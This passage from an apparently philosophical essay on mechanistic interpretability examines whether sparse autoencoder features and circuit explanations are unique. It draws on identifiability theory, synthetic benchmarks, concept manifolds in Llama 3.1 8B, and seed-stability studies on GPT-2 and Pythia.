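It is hard to say in general what makes methods diverse enough. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that the usual definitions, which use probabilistic independence, fail to capture this diversity, and proposes an approach based on eliminating rival explanations. On this approach, a new method is valuable if it can rule out another explanation of the agreement so far. Suppose ten seeds each yield a ring of days. The SAE's loss might favour rings, and an eleventh seed can't rule that out,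 but a method with a different loss can. Or the ring might come from the text, where the names of neighbouring days often occur together, and the network might not use it. The researcher could look for the ring in an untrained network reading the same text, then alter the ring in the trained network to see whether the output changes.

Disagreement can also be informative if it has a pattern. A review of Wimsatt's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of early geneticists, who estimated the distance between two genes from how often they were separated in inheritance. They expected the distances along a chromosome to add up, but for genes far apart the total came out too small, because chromosomes sometimes cross over more than once between two genes, which can hide the separation. Knowing this led to a better model. If features differed between dictionaries in an equally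 regular way, the regularity would need explaining, and a perspectivist would look for the explanation in the dictionaries' settings.

What the methods agree or disagree about also matters. Mechanistic Validity warns that an instrument can't give valid results if it can't reproduce them, and counts this against most SAE features. Whether an SAE passes this test depends on what the researcher is trying to measure. Suppose ten SAEs produced ten different sets of directions for the days of the week, but every set spanned the same plane and placed the days in calendar order around a ring. The SAEs would have failed the test as a way of finding individual features but passed it as a way of finding the ring. The remaining doubt would be whether the ten runs were independent enough to count as separate evidence.

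## Theory and synthetic data: what can be recovered when the true answer is known

When two dictionaries for the same layer disagree, there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating data from features they chose, or by studying a network small enough that they can check every candidate explanation. They can also prove what any method could recover from a given kind of data.

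### Identifiability

An unknown quantity is identifiable if the data and the objective fix a unique value for it. Two numbers are not identifiable from their sum alone, but they are if we also know their difference. For an SAE, the data are the activations and the objective is the loss. If two dictionaries share the lowest possible loss, we cannot choose between them by collecting more data or training longer.

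Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and strengths, ignoring the order of the features and reversals of sign. Matching the network's true concepts, if it has any, is a stronger requirement, and Nelson et al. point out that nobody can check it without access to those concepts. But two runs that disagree can't both have found the one true set, so a realist needs at least agreement between runs.

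### Two dictionaries for one plane

Let dictionary $A$ consist of three directions in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary $B$ of three others, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees:

$$\mathbf{a}_1 = (1, 0), \quad \mathbf{a}_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \mathbf{a}_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

$$\mathbf{b}_1 = \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad \mathbf{b}_2 = (-1, 0), \quad \mathbf{b}_3 = \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

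As in a standard SAE, no feature can have a negative strength. The directions of $A$ divide the plane into three sectors, and one can build any point from the two directions that border its sector. For a point at distance $r$ from the centre and at an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 120 degrees,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{r\sin(120^\circ-\theta)}{\sin 120^\circ}\,\mathbf{a}_1 + \frac{r\sin\theta}{\sin 120^\circ}\,\mathbf{a}_2$$

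The other two sectors work the same way, so $A$ rebuilds every point of the plane using at most two features. So does $B$, which is $A$ turned by 60 degrees. For example, the point (0.866, 0.5), at 30 degrees, is $1.155\,\mathbf{a}_1 + 0.577\,\mathbf{a}_2$ and also $1.155\,\mathbf{b}_1 + 0.577\,\mathbf{b}_3$.

On some points one dictionary is more economical. The point at 60 degrees and distance 1 is $\mathbf{b}_1$ alone, with a total strength of 1, but it is $\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2$ in the other dictionary, with a total strength of 2. At 0 degrees the advantage is reversed. In the sector above, the total strength in $A$ is $2r\cos(\theta - 60^\circ)$. If the points are evenly spread in all directions, its average is

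$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/3}^{\pi/3} 2r\cos\varphi \; d\varphi = \frac{3\sqrt3}{\pi}\,r \approx 1.65\,r$$

and $B$ has the same average. Both dictionaries therefore have perfect reconstruction, the same number of active features and the same sparsity penalty.

Each direction in $A$ is 60 degrees from two directions in $B$ and opposite the third, which gives cosines of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. No feature therefore has a match at the usual threshold of 0.7, even though both dictionaries span the same subspace, the whole plane.

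The number of matches is a poor guide to identifiability here. If $B$ were $A$ rotated by 30 degrees instead of 60, the best cosine would be 0.87 and every feature would match, but the loss would still not favour either dictionary. The number also depends on how signs are treated. Since $\mathbf{b}_2$ is $\mathbf{a}_1$ reversed, a researcher who ignored signs would match all three pairs. These would be poor matches, because $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ are each active on two thirds of the points but active together on only one third. Nelson and colleagues' definition also requires the strengths to agree, so the dictionaries differ under that definition.

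The tie also depends on the data. If every point lay along one of the directions in $A$, then $A$ would need one feature per point and $B$ would need two, so $A$ would have the lower loss. Suppose instead that a real network spread its activity evenly over a plane, and that its later layers favoured no direction in that plane. SAEs trained with different seeds could then return features that don't match, and only the plane and the arrangement of inputs within it would recur. That would favour the structural reading over both realism about individual features and the perspectival reading, because both of those predict that identical settings will give the same features.

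### Conditions for a unique answer

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that the individual directions are identifiable if every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ features, no combination of up to $2K$ features comes close to cancelling out, and the inputs use every group of $K$ features at sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, a different dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every activation exactly must use more than $K$ features on some inputs, and a smaller one must use at least $2K$. These limits apply to rival dictionaries whose own features do not cancel either.

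They explain the idea with a person who describes the view from a window using a small vocabulary. If a tree always stands by a sidewalk, the person might invent a single word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need that word plus another meaning "no sidewalk", which is no shorter than using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". The separate words become more useful as the scenes become more varied.

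The theorem does not apply to the plane, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent (here, $\mathbf{a}_1 + \mathbf{a}_2 + \mathbf{a}_3 = 0$). Other proofs rely on similar conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability for sparse, nearly perpendicular features, even when their number is unknown. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when almost every input has only one active feature.

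An in-between case arises if one feature is active whenever another is, as a general "day" feature might be whenever a "Tuesday" feature is. Let their directions be $\mathbf{a}_i$ and $\mathbf{a}_j$ and their strengths $z_i$ and $z_j$. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

$$z_i\mathbf{a}_i + z_j\mathbf{a}_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,\mathbf{a}_i + z_j\,(\mathbf{a}_j - \lambda\mathbf{a}_i)$$

The right-hand side has a different direction for Tuesday, but the same features are active on the same inputs. As Peng and colleagues point out, the data in this case can determine which inputs activate each feature but not the direction. A realist could accept this by identifying a feature with the set of inputs that activate it instead of with its direction.

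If real networks met the conditions of these theorems, realism about individual features would become more plausible relative to the structural reading. But the theorems assume that true features exist, so they are not evidence for realism. They are more useful for showing that a network violates their conditions. If SAEs of the right size and sparsity reconstructed the activations almost perfectly but still learned different features, at least one condition would have to be false.

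### From synthetic data to a language model

Nelson and colleagues prove that two encoders can use the same dictionary and reconstruct the data equally accurately, yet activate different features on some inputs. Even a perfectly stable dictionary may therefore not be enough to determine which features are active. They also show that both feature directions and strengths are nearly identifiable when the reconstruction error is small, features occur in varied combinations, and each feature is nearly perpendicular to those it occurs with.

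To test this, they generated data from 4,096 random directions in a 768-dimensional space. They trained standard SAEs with different seeds and paired up the features of their dictionaries. The paired features had an average absolute cosine of 0.61, and of the features active in either run on a given input, only 11% were active in both. They then changed the SAE by allowing negative strengths, penalising features that were too far from perpendicular and giving the encoder several steps instead of one. The average absolute cosine rose to 0.999 and the overlap to 99.7%.

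On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the results were quite different:

| SAE | Cosine, synthetic | Overlap, synthetic | Cosine, Pythia-160M | Overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| All three changes | 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.80 | 38% |

The version that was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data was slightly less stable than the standard SAE on the language model by both measures, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that its training did not find the best solution. Another possible explanation is that the model's activations are not sums of a few random directions.

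An experiment on synthetic data with a known answer can show that a pattern is possible and what would produce it. For example, an encoder that is too simple can make two runs disagree even though the data have a unique answer. But the experiment can't show that the same cause produces the disagreement in a language model without separate evidence that the model's activations are like the synthetic ones.

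### Concepts as curved surfaces

The theorems above treat a concept as a single direction, present to a greater or lesser degree. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) consider concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or colour. As the concept varies, the activation moves along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. In their model, an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual picture of features as directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues use the model to define what it would mean for an SAE to recover a manifold, without claiming that networks fit the model.

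The number of features required depends on the smallest flat space that contains the surface. One number, the angle, fixes a position on a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, so it takes two directions to span it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a surface:

- **Capture.** The same small group of features rebuilds every point on the surface. The group has no more features than the flat space has dimensions, and their strengths serve as coordinates.
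- **Shattering.** Each feature is active on its own region of the surface, with little overlap. Seven separate features for the days of the week would shatter the ring of days.
- **Dilution.** Several features are active at every point and their regions overlap heavily, so no small group accounts for the whole surface.

They call shattering and dilution two forms of tiling, because the features cover the surface piece by piece.

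Their recovery theorem gives sufficient conditions for capture. Suppose the surface lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace that exactly $k$ features of the dictionary span, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two features in the dictionary. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the SAE's reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$, then the $k$ features rebuild the surface with an error at most proportional to $\lambda$. For a circle, $k$ is 2 and $\mu$ must be below 1/3, so the lines along which any two features point must be more than about 70 degrees apart.

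The proof covers an idealised procedure that chooses features from the dictionary one at a time, always taking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. It does not cover the SAE's learned encoder. The difference matters even for a ring, because the idealised procedure can use negative strengths and a standard SAE can't. With non-negative strengths, two features can produce only points in the sector between them, so an SAE needs at least three features in the plane to rebuild a ring centred on its offset. But any three directions in a plane include two whose absolute cosine is at least 0.5, which breaks the condition. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary contains a suitable group of features and does not show that training will produce one.

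Even when an SAE captures a concept, it identifies only the subspace, not particular directions within it. For a circle, for example, any two perpendicular directions in its plane work equally well as coordinates. If SAEs captured concepts in real networks this way, with different axes in each run, that would favour the structural reading over realism about individual features.

### A benchmark of known shapes

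To see what SAEs learn in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They made six variants of each and placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 features on two million of these points, varying the cap on active features from 3 to 25.

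For each shape, they picked the few features whose directions best explained its contribution, then measured how much of that contribution these features alone could rebuild. This share was highest with a cap of about four active features. With lower caps, unrelated shapes shared features, and no stable group of features represented any one shape. With higher caps, the SAE spread each shape over many redundant features. Even the best SAE probably captured the shapes only partially, since four of them together span about ten dimensions on average, and four active features can't supply that many coordinates at once.

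If real networks behaved like the benchmark, the results would favour the perspectival reading over realism about individual features. The same data yield coordinates or tiles depending on a setting the researcher chooses, and the change between them is regular. But a realist could give up individual directions and take the shapes to be the network's real features. In the benchmark this would be correct, because the researchers put the shapes there.

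### Surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then looked for such surfaces in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. They gave it sentences that differed in only one respect, such as the temperature in "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the activations at layer 19. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, showed a ring for days of the week, a helix for years and a bowl for colours.

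They steered along these surfaces to test whether the model uses them. For temperature, they averaged the activations within each of several temperature ranges. They then took one sentence, moved its activation in small steps from each average to the next, and let the model continue after the words "which is". The probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly along the way. They also ran tests with days, ages, years and colours.

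This is evidence that position on the surface affects the output, so the surface is not only a by-product of the text. The evidence does not depend on any SAE, because the researchers worked with the activations directly. But they specified each step by its absolute position in activation space, so the experiment didn't test the structural reading's stronger prediction that interventions specified by relations alone should work.

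The team then trained SAEs of five designs, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 65,000 features, and counted how many features it took to reconstruct each surface. The reconstruction kept improving as more features were used, well beyond the number of dimensions the surface needed, which indicates dilution. On the helix of years, some features were active on every year with the same last digit and others tracked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, describes a feature labelled as cold weather that is active at one end of the temperature curve and one labelled as extreme heat that is active at the other.

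Goodfire compares single features to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. Whether perspectivism reduces to realism depends on whether anyone can describe the elephant directly. This is possible in the benchmark, where the true answer is known. In Llama, the closest substitute is principal component analysis, which has its own assumptions, though they are very different from an SAE's.

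### Different features, same surface

Bhalla and colleagues found that directions agreed only weakly from one SAE to another. Patterns of activity agreed slightly better on random text, but strongly across designs on inputs from a single surface. They concluded that different SAEs preserve the geometry but not the features.

This is close to what the structural reading predicts, but a realist would expect much of it too. Bhalla and colleagues point out earlier in the paper that an SAE must preserve the geometry of activations to rebuild them well. Two accurate SAEs would therefore agree about where the inputs lie on a surface even if the network had true individual features that both had missed, so the likelihood ratio between the structural reading and realism is probably not far from 1. The designs also differed in a somewhat regular way. On the ring of days, SAEs with a fixed number of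 active features divided the space by angle, while those with a sparsity penalty divided it along straight boundaries. A perspectivist would expect the method's assumptions to affect the results in this way, although the evidence is a set of plots and not a measured prediction.

If an SAE has scattered a surface over many features, a researcher must find out which ones belong together. Bhalla and colleagues did this with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. If we know which of the other features are active, the model gives the odds that feature $i$ is active too:

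$$\log\frac{P(\text{active})}{P(\text{inactive})} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ reflects how often feature $i$ is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between features $i$ and $j$ after accounting for all the others. Capture produces positive links, because the features in a group are active together. Shattering produces negative links, because the features replace one another along the surface. Dilution produces a mixture of both, which makes groups harder to find.

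On the benchmark, groups of strongly linked features corresponded to the true shapes. For Llama, the team compared five measures of similarity on three features each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links separated the three concepts clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one feature is active given that another is, but the cosine between directions did not. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a previously undescribed group for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

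The test covers only nine features, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping a workaround. It still helps a structuralist, who must specify a relation in advance to answer Newman's objection. On this evidence, that relation should be which features are active together, or the distances among the activations themselves, rather than the angles between feature directions.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

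The same problem arises for explanations of what a network computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search its possible explanations more thoroughly than is possible in a language model.

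They searched in two directions. In the first, they started from the network and listed every circuit, meaning a subset of its neurons and connections, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that assigned a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every neuron and were consistent from layer to layer. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

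They started from algorithms, taking two logical formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. To test the chosen neurons causally, they recorded their activity on one input, inserted it while the network processed another, and checked whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They counted only matches that passed this test for every pair of inputs, and found 159 ways to place the formulas in the network, some for each formula.

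The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, but adding operations beyond about four did not reduce them further.

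Some of these explanations disagree less than the totals suggest. In one network the paper describes in detail, the same two neurons fit both "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". The two formulas give each neuron opposite labels, but those labels divide the inputs in the same way. In the same network, one neuron's activity is lowest when both inputs are true, higher when one is and highest when neither is. A researcher who allows only two values can set the threshold in either gap between these levels, and so call the neuron a detector of "not both" or of "neither". A realist could reply that the neuron has three levels and each label leaves something out, while a perspectivist could say that both labels are true relative to the chosen threshold.

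Other rival explanations differ in substance. For example, either of two neurons can play the role of "at least one" in the same formula, and both placements pass the causal test. If this held in real networks, it would weaken Ayonrinde and Jaburi's no-miracles argument for realism, since more than one explanation could pass demanding causal tests. It would not show that there is no fact about how the network works, because the researchers know every weight in it. It also would not favour strong pragmatism unless different explanations were best for different tasks, and Méloux and colleagues compared them on only one.

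Their discussion leaves several responses open. The pragmatic response is that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Someone who wants uniqueness could demand more of an explanation. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit did not leave a single explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a rival. They find it more promising to require an account of every part of the network, including a causal justification for whatever the explanation leaves out, or to combine many tests. They also consider that uniqueness may be unattainable. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

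### Alternative circuits in larger networks

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models. As a first step towards realism, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Others have since looked for alternative circuits in language models.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with that recorded when the model answered only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the preferred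 answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. A realist can accept this as redundancy, since a network may really contain two sets of neurons that do the same job.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a sequence, using words of different frequencies. The circuits contained different connections, but those found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The method could detect real differences, since it found them in small networks trained to follow two separate rules. The result fits the structural reading, but it also fits a realism that counts only the shared core as the mechanism.

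*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the same non-uniqueness result but reports that its alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable. A realist can't treat the differences between such circuits as harmless by-products of the search, and a structuralist would have to find a relation that the circuits share despite behaving differently.

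## Repeating the extraction with other random seeds and other methods

Realism about individual features and the perspectival reading both predict that every seed will produce the same features, apart from noise. The structural reading requires only that the relations between features recur. The basic test is to train an SAE twice on the same activations with different seeds and compare the two dictionaries.

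### Two runs on the same activations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different random seeds on Pythia-160M. Each SAE had about 32,000 features and was trained on the output of the model's sixth feedforward block, the part of a layer that handles each position in the text separately. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens (words or word fragments) in the same order.

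Features in a dictionary are numbered arbitrarily, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair the features of one dictionary with those of the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose feature A1 of one dictionary has a similarity of 0.9 with feature B1 of the other and 0.7 with B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with its closest match, B1, leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.75.

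They ran the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which help determine when a feature is active. A feature counted as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features met this standard. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% did. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no partner in the other eight.

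Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features on each input, overlapped less than SAEs with a sparsity penalty, and raising $k$ reduced the overlap further.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reporting an average cosine of 0.80 between paired features for TopK SAEs on another layer of Pythia-160M. But their measure is more lenient because it uses only decoder directions and ignores signs, and they picked the settings for each SAE design that gave the most agreement. Their breakdown by frequency is more informative than the average, since the rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, while the most common ones had 0.96.

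Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's result. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) does not resolve this conflict but mentions one suggested cause, that the SAEs differed in how many "dead" (never active) features they had.

### Does seed dependence favour pragmatism?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not an exhaustive list of what the model truly uses. Their evidence supports the second claim, that the list is not exhaustive. For instance, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Anyone who checked a model by reading through a single dictionary could miss such a feature.

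The positive half doesn't follow, because the experiment didn't measure usefulness for any purpose. Weak pragmatism fits any result, and only a comparison of dictionaries across tasks could support strong pragmatism. Seed dependence alone gives no reason to prefer either version of pragmatism to the perspectival or the structural reading, and it fits the structural reading best of the three.

An overlap of 42% is also far more than chance would produce. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 entries, and the cosine of two random directions in a space of that size is typically within about 0.04 of zero. Even the closest of 32,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. The shared features therefore need an explanation as much as the unshared ones do, and a realist can offer one.

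A realist can also attribute the remaining differences between runs to a dictionary of the wrong size. Song and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known features. When the SAE had twice as many features as the data, the average cosine with the true features was 0.95, but the average between runs was 0.77, because several learned features could match the same true one. When the SAE had a tenth as many features as the data, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. In both cases the runs disagreed even though a true set of features existed.

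Peng and colleagues add that an SAE with limited room should recover the most frequent features first, so SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are frequent in both. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across collections, and features frequent in both were more likely to match. With principal component analysis, the share of matching directions was at most 15% and usually near zero. Similar data alone are therefore not enough to produce matching directions, although the SAE's loss might still favour certain directions regardless of what the network has learned.

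A dictionary can also perform well before its features have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features strictly matched the large run's after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet at 5 million tokens, reconstruction and the accuracy with which a single feature could pick out a given concept were already close to the large run's. A pragmatist would accept either dictionary for picking out concepts. But a structuralist would expect the same result if the dictionaries preserved the same relations, and a realist could say that the shorter run had not yet found the right features.

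### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With only two runs, one can't tell a feature that nearly always appears from one that appears half the time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. Only the starting values differed. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated the reappearance probability of each of its features:

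$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(s)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big\}$$

This is the share of the other 95 SAEs that contain a match for feature $i$. They call a feature stable if the share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. The average share was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%. But the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and a match here required only the decoder directions to agree.

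They also compared several SAE designs on the same layer:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

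HierarchicalTopK SAEs must reconstruct well under several caps at once, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. The standard SAE was the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but it reconstructed the activations less well.

The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and they mostly responded to the surface form of words. Automatically written explanations contained the word "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and the word "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

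Gerasimov and colleagues set the strengths of a number of stable features to zero, and separately those of four times as many unstable ones. Removing the unstable features hardly changed the reconstruction. Removing the stable ones damaged it much more, and the difference was similar when GPT-2 predicted the next token from the damaged reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often (0.18% against 0.44%), but removing four times as many more than made up for this. However, stable features include more that are very strongly active, which may explain part of the difference.

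A realist could attribute only part of the instability in this design to insufficient training. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. For dictionaries of the same size, the share varied by model and layer: it was 22% at GPT-2's layer 4, 3% at its layer 10, and between 0.5% and 4% in three layers of Gemma-2-2B.

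Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the features of many runs, dropped near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. A realist can therefore regard the recurring features as the network's own and most of the others as dispensable. But some of the features drifted towards less reproducible directions during the extra training, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction a little.

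### Random networks and shared starting points

Agreement between seeds could also come from the text or the SAE's loss. To check this, researchers have extracted features from untrained networks.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote explanations for a sample of features, then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. The explanations' scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially the larger ones. But features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A convincing explanation of a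 feature, such as the one for Supreme Court citations, is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned it.

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the explanations could still score well. This is evidence against structural idealism as an account of the stable features, because if the loss alone imposed them, they should have recurred in the random network too. The evidence isn't conclusive, since random weights also change the general statistics of the activations.

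Researchers can also create agreement by accident. Brzozowski and Chung found this in comparisons of archetypal SAEs, which build every feature direction out of a fixed set of typical activations. The runs being compared had all started from the same dictionary, so they agreed before any training, which made the method seem to have solved the problem of instability. With random starting points, archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M converged more slowly than ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from a feature to its nearest counterpart was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for TopK SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that agreement is evidence only if the runs started out different and became more similar during training.

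Most of the seed studies have a milder form of this problem because they present the training data in the same order every time, which probably makes the runs easier to match. But part of the disagreement comes from the SAE itself. A standard SAE learns its encoder and decoder separately, so training can settle on different combinations of the two. *Aligned Training* (2026), a companion paper by Brzozowski and Chung, reports that tying them more closely made the dictionaries agree significantly better.

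### Do the unstable features share a subspace?

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many features are unstable not because they are noise, but because different runs recover the same subspace and represent it with different directions. The earlier example of two dictionaries for one plane shows how this can happen. Bhalla and colleagues' curved surfaces would be one source of such subspaces. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, this favours the structural reading of the unstable features.

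The first part of their evidence is the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions fills. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure the spread of the set along perpendicular axes (its singular values) and $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

A set of features spread equally over $r$ axes has an effective rank of $r$. The effective rank of the unstable features was between 59% and 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the main axes of one run's unstable features captured almost as much of another run's unstable features as that other run's own axes did.

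The chance level for this kind of overlap is high. Let $P$ project vectors onto a subspace of dimension $r$ in a space of dimension $d$. For any $d$ perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{e}_i$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \|P\mathbf{e}_i\|^2 = r$$

A random subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, so on average it captures $r/d$ of the squared length of each of these vectors. With 60% of the dimensions, here about 461 of 768, it captures about 60% of any feature's squared length. The share for a single feature is rarely more than 5 percentage points from that average.

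For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues compare the overlap between runs only with the overlap within a run, and do not report the chance level. A fairer score would be

$$\frac{C - r/d}{W - r/d}$$

where $C$ is the share captured by another run's axes and $W$ the share captured by the run's own. With invented values of $W = 0.95$ and $r/d = 0.60$, a $C$ of 0.90 would give 0.86 and a $C$ of 0.65 would give 0.14. Without the correction, even 0.65 sounds like a substantial overlap.

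Overlap above chance could still arise simply because GPT-2's activations vary more along some directions than others, and features of every kind may align with the high-variance directions. One test is whether the unstable axes from one run capture another run's stable features equally well.

A third piece of evidence avoids the problem of chance overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run and applied it to another, where it did almost as well. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.7. If about a tenth of features are unstable, a classifier that called every feature unstable would score only about 0.18. So unstable features lie in similar regions of activation space from run to run, though this doesn't show that the runs divide one subspace in different ways.

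Gerasimov and colleagues also built a synthetic example to show that the mechanism can work. It had 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, and the 20 about a quarter of the time. This time they included a random baseline, and the overlap between runs was clearly above it.

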